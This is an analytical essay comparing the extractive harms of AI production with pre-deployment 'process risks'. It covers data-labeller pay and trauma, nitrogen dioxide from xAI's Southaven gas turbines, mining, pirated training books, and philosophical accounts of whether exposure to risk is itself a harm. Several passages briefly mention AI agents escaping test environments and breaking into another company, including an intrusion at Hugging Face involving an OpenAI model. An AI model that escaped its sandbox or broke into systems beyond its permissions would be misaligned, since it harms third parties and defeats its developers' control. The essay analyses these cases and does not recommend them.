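A union that wants to organise these workers has an interest in the result, and the 160 respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, so badly treated workers may be overrepresented. The pay is about twice the US federal minimum wage, though many states set a higher minimum. The survey is decent evidence that insecure, poorly paid data work exists even in a rich country, but weak evidence of how common it is across the industry. Developers also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and check training material, often at several times the surveyed workers' rate.

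Most of the evidence on workers' mental health comes from interviews. Equidem, a labour-rights organisation, interviewed data labellers and content moderators in countries including Colombia, Ghana and Kenya for *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025). It recorded dozens of reports of psychological harm, such as anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress. Some data workers see violent or sexual material because developers want filters that will block it.

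Interviews like these can show that the harm happens and what it is like, but not how common it is. They also group people who moderate social networks with people who do work for AI. A moderator who removes videos from a social network may be doing nothing for AI, so only some of these injuries result from building models.

### The gas turbines outside Memphis

The best-measured case of harm to a host community involves gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. They belong to xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Connecting a large data centre to the electricity grid can take years, so xAI installed the turbines on trailers about 1.5 kilometres from its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It had 18 in the summer of 2025, 57 by June 2026 and 69 by August.

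Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which harms health directly and helps form ozone and fine particles. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an hourly satellite record to compare the air within five kilometres of the turbines with the air in similar areas 10 to 20 kilometres away. They then compared that difference with the difference on the same days and hours in the previous two years. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half.

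In a second satellite's data on 656 urban locations in the United States, no other location had shown such an anomalous increase in any year since 2020. The turbines were very likely the cause. The increase grew as xAI added them, was strongest close to them and spread downwind. Two older power plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it, and construction work before the turbines arrived had caused no detectable increase.

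About 116,000 people live in the area where Qiang and colleagues found the largest increases. Roughly two-thirds of them live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. Three-quarters of the area's residents are Black, and 27% live below the federal poverty line, compared with 18% in the surrounding Tennessee county and 10% in the Mississippi one.

A satellite measures the total nitrogen dioxide between the ground and the upper part of the lower atmosphere, but people breathe only the air near the ground. The nearest official ground monitor that was recently active is 25 kilometres away. Parents therefore can't use the satellite results or the official monitoring network to find out whether the air at a particular school exceeds the federal limit.

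#### How many people are dying?

Qiang and colleagues estimated that the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, which they valued at $49 million. They calculated emissions based on the turbine models and running times, then used an air-quality model to predict how much fine-particle pollution would form and whom it would reach. With more recent evidence on how deadly such particles are, the estimate rises to 8.5 deaths a year. The analysis leaves out ozone, childhood asthma and the particles the turbines emit directly.

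These deaths are statistical estimates, so individual victims cannot be identified, and most would not live near the site. The particles take hours to form, and in the model half the deaths occur more than about 150 kilometres away. The estimated deaths are spread over many states, with more than 80% outside Mississippi. The sharp rise in nitrogen dioxide, however, affects the people of southern Memphis.

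The true number of deaths could be much higher. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) estimated emissions directly from satellite images and got about 870 kilograms an hour after February 2026, compared with Qiang and colleagues' average of 216 from April to July. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher estimate would imply about 18 deaths a year instead of 4.4.

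Neither method is obviously better. Gauld and colleagues' technique underestimated the known emissions of seven power plants, so they multiplied their result for Southaven by 1.78, a correction that may not suit a city. Qiang and colleagues assumed how hard each turbine was running, although records of gas deliveries gave a similar answer. The lower estimate is about five times what Mississippi will allow from the permanent plant it has approved for the same site, and the higher estimate is 19 times that limit.

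The regional grid still gets some of its power from coal. When Qiang and colleagues counted sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles as well as nitrogen oxides, they found that the turbines did about as much damage per unit of electricity as the grid. Switching Colossus 2 to the grid might have moved much of the harm elsewhere without reducing it.

Selective catalytic reduction equipment removes most of the nitrogen oxides from a turbine's exhaust, and 14 of the turbines at Southaven have it. The turbines without it produced 78% of the electricity and 98% of the nitrogen oxides. Fitting it to all of them would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths without reducing computing power.

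Most of the turbines lack the device partly because the authorities treated them as temporary. On a new turbine, it prevents damage worth about one and a half times its cost over 30 years, but over a stay of one or two years it prevents damage worth much less than its cost. Mississippi also has little reason to insist on it, since even over 30 years the damage prevented inside the state comes to less than a third of the cost. Officials can get this wrong without being callous, by counting only the damage prevented at one site, in one year and within one state.

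#### Permits and the lawsuit

In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no air permits because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 over 27 of the turbines. It is asking the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by lawyers for the NAACP, puts the plant half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school.

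On 30 October 2026 a federal judge, Debra Brown, refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI. She rejected the argument that the turbines were exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). The regulator's contrary opinion did not bind the court. The decision let the suit go ahead but did not settle whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). Residents have brought a separate class action over noise (Route Fifty, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, 2026).

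The US government has tried to stop the NAACP's suit. The same court turned down one attempt on 19 October, but by then the government had also asked an appeals court to pause the case. In a brief supporting that request, xAI wrote that the US military "relies on Grok for targeting operations", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

That claim is about who benefits, so it bears on whether the harm is extractive. If Grok helps defend the country, people in southern Memphis benefit, but no more than people in Oregon, who don't have to breathe the exhaust. A data centre also brings some construction jobs and tax revenue to the local area. But local benefits would have to be very large for most of the gain from Colossus 2 to go to people near the turbines, and nothing in the case so far suggests that they are.

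Some of the pollution comes from using AI rather than building it, because Colossus 2 also runs Grok for the public. The satellite studies cannot separate the two sources.

Results from xAI's first Memphis data centre, which also used gas turbines, are much less clear. At TIME's request, University of Tennessee researchers examined nitrogen dioxide levels and found that the area's average had risen by 3%, while peak levels beside the site had risen by 79%. MLK50 reported that the city commissioned air tests on two days in June 2025, and that its news release called the results "definitive and reassuring" but also described them as a snapshot. Two days of tests cannot rule out occasional peaks. However, the 3% rise in the average is small, and the Southaven findings do not necessarily apply to the earlier site.

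### Minerals and water

A 2022 study by Owen and colleagues in *Nature Sustainability* compared the locations of 5,097 mining projects around the world with maps of Indigenous and peasant land. Muldoon and colleagues cite its estimate that 70% of deposits containing nickel, zinc, cobalt or tungsten are on such land. Valdivia cites the same study's figure that 62% of the projects are in places with a high risk of drought.

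This large dataset records where minerals are, but not how mining affects the people who live there. A project on Indigenous land might have the community's agreement, or might never open. Owen and colleagues studied minerals for energy-transition technologies such as batteries and wind turbines, and did not set out to measure demand from AI.

AI is plainly a small part of demand for most of these minerals. Muldoon and colleagues cite a 2024 figure that chips for training AI in data centres made up less than 1% of all high-end chips. That share has probably grown since then, and it doesn't measure AI's share of metal use, since data centres also need cables, transformers and backup batteries. Most cobalt, for example, goes into batteries, so closing every AI company would probably not end child labour in Congo's cobalt mines.

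Valdivia's fieldwork in Mexico has a similar problem. The state of Querétaro had 10 data centres in 2023 and plans for 18 more. Valdivia met a man from Maconí, an Indigenous community in the state, who was protesting about water in the state capital. The community's well had dried up, and people spent four hours a day fetching a few litres each.

It is a moving account of what losing water means, but it is much weaker evidence of harm that AI has already done than the measurements from Southaven. The man blamed drought and a mine, and Maconí is about 150 kilometres from the capital, where the data centres' water use worries Valdivia. The link to AI is that the capital's industrial parks might one day draw on Maconí's water. That fear is reasonable, and it is a good reason to ask who will get the water before approving another 18 data centres.

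### Books taken without permission

In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, but it had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was "fair use", which US copyright law allows without permission, but that building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not.

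Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Many of the seven million files were duplicates, and others didn't qualify because nobody had registered the copyright in the United States in time. As a result, some authors got nothing even though Anthropic had taken their work in the same way.

The payment was for piracy. In Alsup's view, a company that buys one second-hand copy of a novel may train on it without asking or paying the novelist. This would do little to reassure an ethics researcher who objects to training without consent, and the researcher would have to explain what the novelist loses. The obvious loss is future sales, if models fill the market with cheap competing books. Alsup dismissed this worry, comparing it to complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same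 court, rejected that comparison in a similar case against Meta. He thought such losses could well make training unlawful, but ruled for Meta because the writers suing the company had offered no real evidence of them.

So it is well documented that authors' work was taken, but not what they lost as a result. Authors can at least hire lawyers and show that the work is theirs. Thomas and colleagues also mention companies that collect biometric data, such as images of faces, from people who do not know about it and so are in a worse position to complain.

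### If the job is better than nothing, can it be a harm?

A defender of data work might argue that employers don't harm the people who do it. Workers choose the job freely because it is better than their other options, and they would be poorer without it.

The argument applies only to people who made a deal. The residents of southern Memphis didn't agree to breathe nitrogen dioxide in return for anything, and the novelists didn't sell their books to Anthropic. It also depends on workers knowing what they are agreeing to. Someone who takes a job labelling pictures and learns only later that the pictures show murders didn't knowingly agree to that work.

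For workers who do know, the argument is a strong one. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer considered it in *Exploitation* (1996) and concluded that a deal can benefit both sides, have their full consent, and still be exploitative. For example, a driver is stuck in a snowdrift at night on an empty road, and a tow-truck operator who normally charges $150 demands $2,000. The driver reasonably agrees, because the alternative is freezing. The driver is better off than if the truck had never come, but the operator has still taken unfair advantage.

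Wertheimer was using two comparisons. The driver is better off than with no deal at all, but $1,850 worse off than with a fair deal. The defender of data work makes only the first comparison, while a worker who complains of exploitation is making the second, so both can be correct about the same job.

Wertheimer considered a price fair if it was roughly what a competitive market would produce, where neither side can profit from the other's desperation. This test works well for the tow truck, since drivers pay $150 on a normal day. It is less helpful to data workers. If thousands of people around the world compete for the same simple tasks, $2 an hour may be the competitive price, and on Wertheimer's account an employer who pays it may not be exploiting anyone.

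A critic could reply that the market isn't competitive, because a few large buyers set the terms and workers can't see what others earn. That may be true in places, but showing it requires evidence about labour markets beyond a survey of low wages. The critic could instead judge pay by another standard, such as a wage that covers a decent life. If a fair wage is $10 an hour and the employer pays $4, the worker is $4 an hour better off than without the job but $6 worse off than with fair pay.

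The measured size of a harm can depend more on the standard used to judge it than on any of the facts. Sahebi and Formosa cite an estimate by Hickel and colleagues that poorer countries lost $242 trillion between 1990 and 2015 because rich ones appropriated their resources and labour. Hickel and colleagues valued both at rich-country prices. An economist who thinks market prices are fair could accept all the trade data and find a far smaller loss, or none.

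Wertheimer also shared the worry that banning a job, even an exploitative one, may leave the worker with nothing. A developer that has to pay more in Kenya might move the work to another country or have a model do it. This is a good argument against closing the labelling offices, but a much weaker one against paying workers for waiting time or warning them about what they will see, since these would cost a company little compared with building a leading model.

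The political philosopher Iris Marion Young would have first asked why the worker's other options are so bad. Her *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) is about structural injustice, in which a society's ordinary workings leave some people at constant risk of deprivation or domination while giving others more opportunities. Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness although no landlord, employer or official has treated her badly. They all followed the usual rules, which together left her without a flat she could afford.

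On this view, saying that the work is "better than no job" is part of the problem, because it takes the worker's poverty as given, when trade rules, weak labour laws and large companies' decisions about where to locate all helped to produce it. A manager who pays the going rate may be blameless and still take part in an injustice. Young thought that people who contribute to the processes behind such an injustice share a responsibility to change them, and that those with more power and privilege can bear more of that responsibility. She did not want to punish everyone involved.

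When responsibility is spread across a supply chain, it can easily happen that nobody is held responsible. Sharma's (2025) university thesis, *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism*, tries to avoid this by tracing who holds power along the chain. Sharma finds that power is concentrated among multinational companies near the customer's end and concludes that they are morally responsible. The thesis calls the harm of mining for AI "avoidable" because companies could foresee it, and the exploitation of data workers "deliberate" because those with power keep the arrangement going on purpose.

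It is much harder to show that a company acts in order to keep workers poor than to show that it benefits from low wages. Calling a harm "avoidable" rather than "deliberate" therefore requires less proof, and it is often sufficient. The pollution at Southaven, for instance, was avoidable whether or not xAI wanted to pollute southern Memphis, because cleaner equipment existed and some of the turbines on the same site already had it.

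### Are these harms really about AI?

Cobalt mines supplied phone makers long before anyone trained a large language model, and companies built polluting power plants for a century before that. Perhaps critics are describing how the world economy works in general, rather than a problem specific to AI.

Thomas and colleagues anticipated this objection and called it "not incorrect but misguided". They accept the overlap with other electronics, but see it as a reason to borrow methods from industries that already check their suppliers, rather than a reason to ignore the harms. They also argue that AI has worsened some old problems and added new ones. For example, developers adapt one large model for many purposes, which complicates the supply chain, and training such models gives companies a reason to take personal data and creative work on a new scale.

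Valdivia points out that AI's supply chain includes the electronics industry's entire supply chain, as well as data-labelling firms and the data centres where models train. Sahebi and Formosa also accept that resource extraction isn't specific to AI, but argue that certain labour practices are.

Thomas and colleagues are right that sharing a harm with other industries does not excuse it. A factory can't defend dumping waste in a river by pointing out that its neighbours do the same. But the objection can also be about who should act. If AI accounts for a tiny part of the demand for cobalt, then pressing AI companies to fix problems at the mines may achieve little, and pressing battery makers might do more good.

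That version is strong for minerals but weak for data work, since the people who rate chatbot answers have their jobs only because somebody is training a chatbot. It is also weak for books that a developer copied to train its own model, and it hardly applies to Southaven, where one company installed the turbines to power one data centre. Even in Southaven, the best remedy may not be specific to AI. Qiang and colleagues want emission standards that apply to a turbine wherever it is used, which would protect people living near a steel mill just as well.

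## How to tell the two kinds of harm apart

A limit on turbine exhaust would make sense for a steel mill, but the sealed networks of level 5 security would make little sense there, because theft of the mill's records would put the public in little danger. An AI developer may need such a network because a thief could use its model to help attack a hospital.

One way to tell a process risk from an extractive harm is to check whether the harm depends on what the model can do. The table lists five other points of comparison, with the usual answers.

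| | Pre-deployment process risk | Extractive harm |
|---|---|---|
| Does it depend on what the model can do? | Yes | Mostly no |
| Does it occur when everything goes to plan? | Usually not | Usually |
| Is it certain or only possible? | Mostly only possible | Often already happening |
| Can anyone name the victims? | Rarely in advance | Often as a group, less often as individuals |
| How large and reversible is it? | Small so far, but possibly enormous; nobody can recall copied weights | Grows with production; ranges from unpaid wages to deaths |
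| What would put it right? | Security, monitoring and limits on the model | Better pay, cleaner equipment, consent, compensation |

### Which points matter most

Under the EU's AI Act, a "systemic risk" must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, according to the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*. One feature of such risks listed in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is that the risk grows with a model's capabilities.

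Extractive harm depends instead on how much gas, metal and labour a developer uses. More capable models have often needed more of all three, so the two kinds of harm can grow together, but they don't have to. If a developer trained a much better model with half the electricity, people living nearby would breathe less exhaust, but the model would be more dangerous if stolen.

A process risk usually turns into harm when something fails, such as when a thief gets past security or an agent escapes its test environment, whereas extractive harm usually requires no failure. For example, a data worker can lose three hours of pay waiting for tasks even if the software works perfectly and every manager follows the rules.

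The AI Act reflects this difference by defining a "serious incident" as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that leads to a death, serious damage to someone's health or certain other grave results. Turbine exhaust can seriously damage someone's health without any AI system malfunctioning.

Certainty is a less reliable way to tell the two kinds of harm apart. At Southaven the extra pollution is certain, but nobody knows whether a particular child will get asthma from it. A model theft that is unlikely in any one year may become likely over a decade if developers protect valuable models poorly.

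Whether victims can be named doesn't separate the two kinds of harm either. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim of a process risk, although nobody could have picked it out beforehand. Some victims of extraction can be named too. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), a study of software that imitates speech, describes companies that took the voices of actors, including Beverly Standing, to train their models. But nobody can name the people whom the Southaven turbines are estimated to kill each year. Even a patient who could trace an illness to a data centre might not know whom to blame, because AI's demand is hard to separate from that of other computing, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

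The two kinds of harm are easier to tell apart by size in their worst cases than in typical ones. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists "asymmetric impact", where a few people or events cause disproportionate damage, as one feature of systemic risk. A single theft could cause damage of this kind. Extractive harm tends to grow in proportion to production, so it can become large without any single major event.

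*California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the most advanced models, defines a "catastrophic risk" as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. At the lower estimate of 4.4 deaths a year, the Southaven turbines would cause more than 50 deaths in 12 years. Those deaths would still not meet the definition, because they would not come from a single incident or result from anything a model did.

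Whether a harm can be undone doesn't separate the two kinds either. Delaney and colleagues note that theft takes a model entirely out of the developer's control. No court order can guarantee that every copy is deleted. But a death from air pollution is just as permanent, and some process risks are easy to undo, such as leaked login credentials, which a company can replace in an afternoon.

The remedies differ mostly because of the two points at the top of the table. A developer can reduce harms that depend on what a model can do by limiting its abilities or access to it, and can try to prevent failures that cause harm. Neither approach helps a data worker whose low pay is part of the plan. Helping that worker requires changing the plan, by raising the pay or paying for waiting time.

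*Thinking Upstream* (2023) suggests applying human rights law to the working conditions of low-paid data workers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, names four responses to harm in its title, and all four could help such a worker. She could challenge a decision about her pay, have an error corrected, receive compensation for past losses and work under a better contract in future. Compensation would help much less after a pandemic that began with a stolen model, because the damage could exceed what the developer could pay.

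### Two questions

Dependence on capability and the need for a failure can be turned into two questions:

- Would the harm vanish if the model were useless?
- Would the harm occur on a day when nothing went wrong?

The useless-model question is which harms would remain if the developer bought the same chips, burned the same gas and hired the same workers, but the finished model produced only gibberish. Production has to stay the same in this comparison because a developer that expected its model to be useless would never have built it, and the harms of production would vanish too.

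In the ordinary-day question, "nothing went wrong" means that events went as the developer planned. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) instead sorted 1,725 risks from 74 documents partly by intent, meaning whether the harm is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. That distinction is useful for many purposes, but it doesn't separate a thief who steals a model to attack a hospital from an employer who cuts wages, because both expect the result. The developer's plan does separate them, because it included the wage cut but not the theft.

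A plan can also go smoothly and still be wrong or illegal. If the court finds that xAI needed permits for its turbines, the exhaust will still have come from machines working as xAI intended.

The two questions give four combinations:

| | Needs something to go wrong | Occurs on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| **Vanishes if the model is useless** | Typical process risk: agents under test break into another company | Harmful use that the developer intends: an internal model finds the lowest pay that data workers will accept |
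| **Remains if the model is useless** | Industrial accident: a chip plant spills chemicals | Typical extractive harm: a data centre's turbines pollute the air |

The questions help sort harms but do not replace the definitions. The overworked engineer with millions of dollars in shares would have fallen ill even if the model had been useless and everything had gone to plan, but her illness is not an extractive harm.

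### The questions applied to hard cases

**A powerful model that nobody uses.** After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved, an internal research prototype. If the prototype stayed in storage forever, it would do no damage on an ordinary day, and a thief could do nothing dangerous with it if it were useless. Storing it therefore clearly creates a process risk, though encryption may make that risk very small. California's definition of catastrophic risk explicitly covers risks from a model's "storage".

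The harm done in building the model remains even if nobody ever uses it. That harm can still be called extractive, because the chip makers were paid and the developer learned from the experiment, while a miner injured supplying the raw materials received no share of the profits or the knowledge.

If someone steals the weights of a model that can do no more than a free one that anyone can download, the theft adds almost nothing to the danger to outsiders. It is a crime against the developer, who has lost valuable property, but not a process risk. This holds only if the stolen model would still be no more capable than the free one after the thief trained it further or connected it to better tools.

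The classification changes if the stolen model has memorised personal information from its training data, such as patients' addresses. The theft could then harm those patients even if the model were no good at anything else, as an ordinary data breach would. Slattery and colleagues include this kind of leak in their catalogue.

**A data worker traumatised by labelling.** Many workers whose health suffers from viewing disturbing content stay in the job because they have few other opportunities, according to *You Can't Get There From Here* (2025), a paper on the future of information science. The job requires them to view this content, which does the same damage whether or not the resulting filter works. If the worker gets little of the benefit, the trauma is clearly an extractive harm.

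The distinction would be less clear if the worker's job were to read violent stories written by the model. A useless model could not write anything upsetting enough to cause the trauma, so this harm would depend partly on capability. It would still be extractive, because the worker would suffer the trauma while the developer got the safer product.

**Fumes from a data centre's generators.** Fumes from generators that run every day are easy to classify because they don't depend on the model and are a normal result of making electricity. Many data centres also have diesel generators that run mainly during power cuts. A power cut means there is a problem with the grid, but the operator bought the generators for that situation, so their fumes are still expected.

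**An accidental spill at a chip plant.** If a valve fails and solvent gets into a river, the harm is not a process risk, because it doesn't depend on the model's abilities. But unlike most extractive harms, it doesn't happen on an ordinary day, because it is an industrial accident. Preventing it takes inspections and better valves, much as preventing a theft takes better security.

The spill can also be an extractive harm, because it hurts people downstream while most of the benefit of making chips goes elsewhere. The definition does not require the harm to be deliberate or regular. The case for calling it extractive is stronger if the plant has a spill every year because its owner saves money on maintenance. Spills are then a predictable result of how the owner runs the plant, even if their timing is not.

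Suppose a labelling platform pays data workers $15 an hour, and a manager could cut that to $14 without losing many of them. The developer instead sets pay with an unreleased model, which is better at predicting who will accept less and lowers the average to $13. A worker paid that average for 29 hours a week loses $58 a week. Of that, $29 would have been lost anyway, and the other $29 is due to the model's better predictions.

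This looks like extraction because everything has gone to plan, but the workers would not lose the second $29 if the model were useless. If they are independent contractors, they are also outside the developer, and the harm began with internal use, so this part of the loss meets both definitions. The developer could prevent it by forbidding staff to use the model this way. A minimum rate of $15 would protect the workers from the whole cut, whether it came from a manager or a model.

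The concentration of power that Apollo Research worries about is similar, because it could result from a model that does exactly what the developer wants. A process risk can therefore arise without a failure, and an extractive harm can occur when something has gone wrong. When the two questions give different answers, the useless-model question is the better guide to whether something is a process risk, because the definition requires the harm to depend on the model's capability but does not require a failure.

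Not every harm that depends on capability is a process risk. Hutiri and colleagues describe some voice actors who signed contracts allowing unlimited use of their recordings years before today's speech software existed. If the software had been useless, they would still have lost control over their voices, but they would have kept their income. Their loss of income depends on the model being good, but the loss results mainly from selling the product to customers, so it is a harm of release.

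### Why "actual versus speculative" fails

These questions are still worth asking, even though the published research makes extractive harms look real and process risks look speculative. According to *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, 62% of the studies it reviewed on AI's environmental impact were quantitative, while 86% of the work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, was conceptual.

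Those figures describe how researchers study different subjects, not whether the harms are real. Existential risk is only the most extreme harm that safety researchers worry about. Others, such as a stolen password or a break-in at another company, are much easier to document.

Whether a harm has already happened does not show which of the two kinds it is. The break-ins of 2026, for example, were process risks that turned into real intrusions. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, judged that the immediate consequences at Hugging Face were limited but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. A disaster at a hospital is still speculative, but it is the same kind of risk as the intrusion that happened.

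Extractive harms also include some that have not happened. For example, the villagers of Maconí fear that data centres may one day take their water. Calling this harm extractive does not show that it will happen, so the forecast needs evidence, just as a forecast about stolen models does.

### Why "before versus after release" fails

Whether a harm occurs before release doesn't distinguish the two kinds, since both concepts concern what happens before a customer gets the product. Thomas and colleagues contrast harms earlier in the supply chain with "deployment harms", which emerge when people use a system or afterwards. In the collection by Slattery and colleagues, 13% of the risks arise before deployment and 62% after it. The rest span both periods or have no clear date.

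Process risks and extractive harms can both start before release, so timing doesn't tell them apart. Timing doesn't neatly separate them from the harms of ordinary use either, because weights stolen during training may cause damage years after release.

Extraction continues after release. Running a model uses energy and water, as training does. Attard-Frost and Widder also count the disposal of worn-out hardware among the harms of AI's supply chain.

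The release date can be hard to identify. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after categories simplify a process in which developers release a model, monitor it, retrain it and release it again. A data worker who rates a chatbot's answers today may be helping both to correct a product that millions of people already use and to train its unreleased successor.

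## Whether exposing people to a risk already harms them

Suppose nobody ever steals the research prototype that OpenAI encrypted after the Hugging Face break-in. The stored weights would have exposed people to a small danger for years, but that danger would never have materialized. Philosophers disagree about whether such exposure harms anyone, and they have debated the question mostly using examples about guns.

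### Worse off than otherwise

On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms you if it leaves you worse off, all things considered, than you would have been without it. Bowen (2022) adopts this account in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* and points out that harm in this sense does not depend on blame. A falling tree can harm you as much as a person who drops one on you, and someone who justifiably fights off an attacker still harms the attacker.

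Extractive costs usually count as harm on this account. A child in southern Memphis who gets asthma from turbine exhaust is worse off than she would have been without the turbines. Exploitative work is less clear, because it may still leave a worker better off than having no job. Even a data worker traumatised by violent pictures could be better off overall, if her wages help her more than the trauma hurts her.

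Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, rejects offsetting injuries with benefits in this way. If a rescuer has to break a woman's arm to save her life, Perry thinks the rescuer has harmed her, though with an excellent justification, because a broken arm and a saved life can't be combined into a single total. On this view, the data worker's trauma is a harm no matter how much she earns.

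Perry would also judge harm by comparing people with how they were before, instead of how they would have been otherwise. In an American case from 1927, two fires joined and burned down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Whoever lit one of them could say that the house would have burned anyway, so on the counterfactual account that fire did no harm. Perry finds this hard to believe, since the owner had a house before the fires and not after. An AI company might similarly say that a rival would have installed the same turbines, but this excuse fails if harm is judged by comparing the neighbours' health before and after.

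A process risk that never materializes seems to cause no harm under either comparison. If no one ever steals the weights, a hospital patient is no worse off than before, and no worse off than if the developer had deleted the weights.

Bowen's main example is a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate. She pulls the trigger once, no bullet comes out, and she never does it again. Philosophers call a risk "pure" if the injury never happens and the person in danger never learns of the risk. They set aside cases where the person finds out, because fear and precautions are ordinary harms. For example, a hospital that buys new defences after reading about a theft has lost money even if nobody attacks it.

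Nearly everyone agrees that the woman did something wrong. Whether she also harmed her housemate matters because many people follow John Stuart Mill in thinking that the state may restrict someone's liberty only to prevent harm to others. It matters in court as well. Negligence law generally gives people no claim for mere exposure to a risk, a rule that Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, challenge. (This is a different Perry.)

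### Preferences and arithmetic

Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that risk is itself a harm. People have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks and prefer not to face a chance of injury. Thwarting that preference makes them worse off, so whoever imposes the risk harms them immediately. If Finkelstein is right, a developer that stores a dangerous model badly has already harmed everyone who would rather not face the danger.

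Bowen replies that most preferences not to be at risk matter only because of something else the person wants. When a man wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski, getting it does him no good if he never gets there. Similarly, a patient wants the weights to stay safe so that no one attacks her hospital, and if no one does, she has what she cared about. Bowen allows that Finkelstein's argument might work for any people who hate being at risk for its own sake. But then the woman with the revolver would harm only a housemate with that unusual preference, and what she did is wrong whoever her housemate is.

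Counting risk as a harm also creates a problem when harms are added up. Suppose an electric shock does 100 units of harm, and one person faces a 50% chance of it while another faces 25%. If risk does harm in proportion to its probability, the first person has suffered 50 units and the second 25 before anything happens. If both then get the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, although the shock itself hurt them equally.

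Finkelstein answers that the injury absorbs the risk, so both totals are 100. Bowen objects that the shock would then add 50 units for one person and 75 for the other. Finkelstein could perhaps accept that, because the person at greater risk was already worse off when the shock came. It is harder to explain why a harm someone has already suffered should be absorbed into a later one. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou defends a version of the preference view but concedes that it is widely unpopular.

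### Traps that nobody steps in

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that exposing people to a risk narrows their options. He starts from Joseph Raz's idea that people can run their own lives only if they have enough acceptable options. If someone sets a trap on a path, you can no longer walk there safely, even if you don't know about the trap and go another way. Oberdiek counts losing that safe option as a setback to your autonomy, though not a material one.

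This fits some AI cases well. If thieves with a stolen model were preparing to attack a particular hospital, its patients would have lost a safe place to go for treatment. Pollution can take away options too, such as letting a child with weak lungs play outside.

Oberdiek's account fits the sleeping housemate less well, because it is hard to say which option she lost. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, gives the example of someone who fires at a person in a coma. The victim wasn't going to choose anything, yet firing at her is as serious as firing at anyone else. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, objects that risk "limits" options only metaphorically, since the victim may have just as many choices as before. Oberdiek could answer that walking down a path with a trap is a different option from walking down a safe one.

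Small risks are a bigger problem for applying Oberdiek's view to AI. A one-in-a-million risk hardly makes a hospital unacceptable, and people accept greater risks whenever they take a long drive. His explanation therefore fits a serious risk to a few people better than a slight risk to millions, and a reasonably well-guarded model probably poses only a slight risk to any one person.

### Being a target

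Placani thinks Oberdiek misdescribes what is wrong with shooting at someone. The victim of an attempted murder would complain that somebody tried to kill her, not that she had lost the option of stepping to the left.

Placani's claim that exposing people to a risk already harms them covers only cases where someone intentionally puts others at risk, without their consent and with the aim of harming them. Doing so treats the victim as a target and denies her equal moral standing. Placani counts dignity among a person's basic interests, so an attack on it harms the victim even if a shot fired at her misses, and even if she is in a coma.

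Bowen argues that this reverses the explanation. Shooting at people is disrespectful because we already have a duty not to endanger them, so the disrespect can't explain the duty. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2021), argues that any harm the contempt does isn't caused by the risk. If the gunman has loaded a blank by mistake, he shows the victim the same contempt, but she is never in danger.

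Even if Placani is right, few process risks would count as harms in themselves. A hacker who uses a stolen model to attack a hospital is targeting its patients, but the developer who guarded the model carelessly wasn't targeting anyone. Placani leaves open which careless acts might also damage dignity.

### Can a mere chance do anything to anyone?

Rowe has a more general objection. Something harms a person only if it interferes with their interests, and Rowe doubts that a probability can interfere with anything. If the probability is only somebody's degree of belief, it exists in that person's mind and cannot affect anyone else.

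For the case where the probability is instead a fact about the world, Rowe imagines a gun connected to a lottery machine with twenty balls. The gun points at a man on a park bench who knows nothing about it, and it fires if ball 13 comes out. A perfect predictor works out that ball 13 won't come out. Someone looking after the man's interests who knew of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk. Yet if the risk were itself a harm, it would be worth paying something to remove it.

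Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that Rowe has the wrong idea of probability. Stefánsson takes a risk to be the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have if she knew all the relevant facts that anyone could know. Facts about the world determine that probability, much as they determine the temperature, and heat can make a run unsafe even if the runner has no thermometer. On this view, if a perfect predictor could know that ball 13 won't come out, the man was never at risk, so the example can't show that real risks are harmless.

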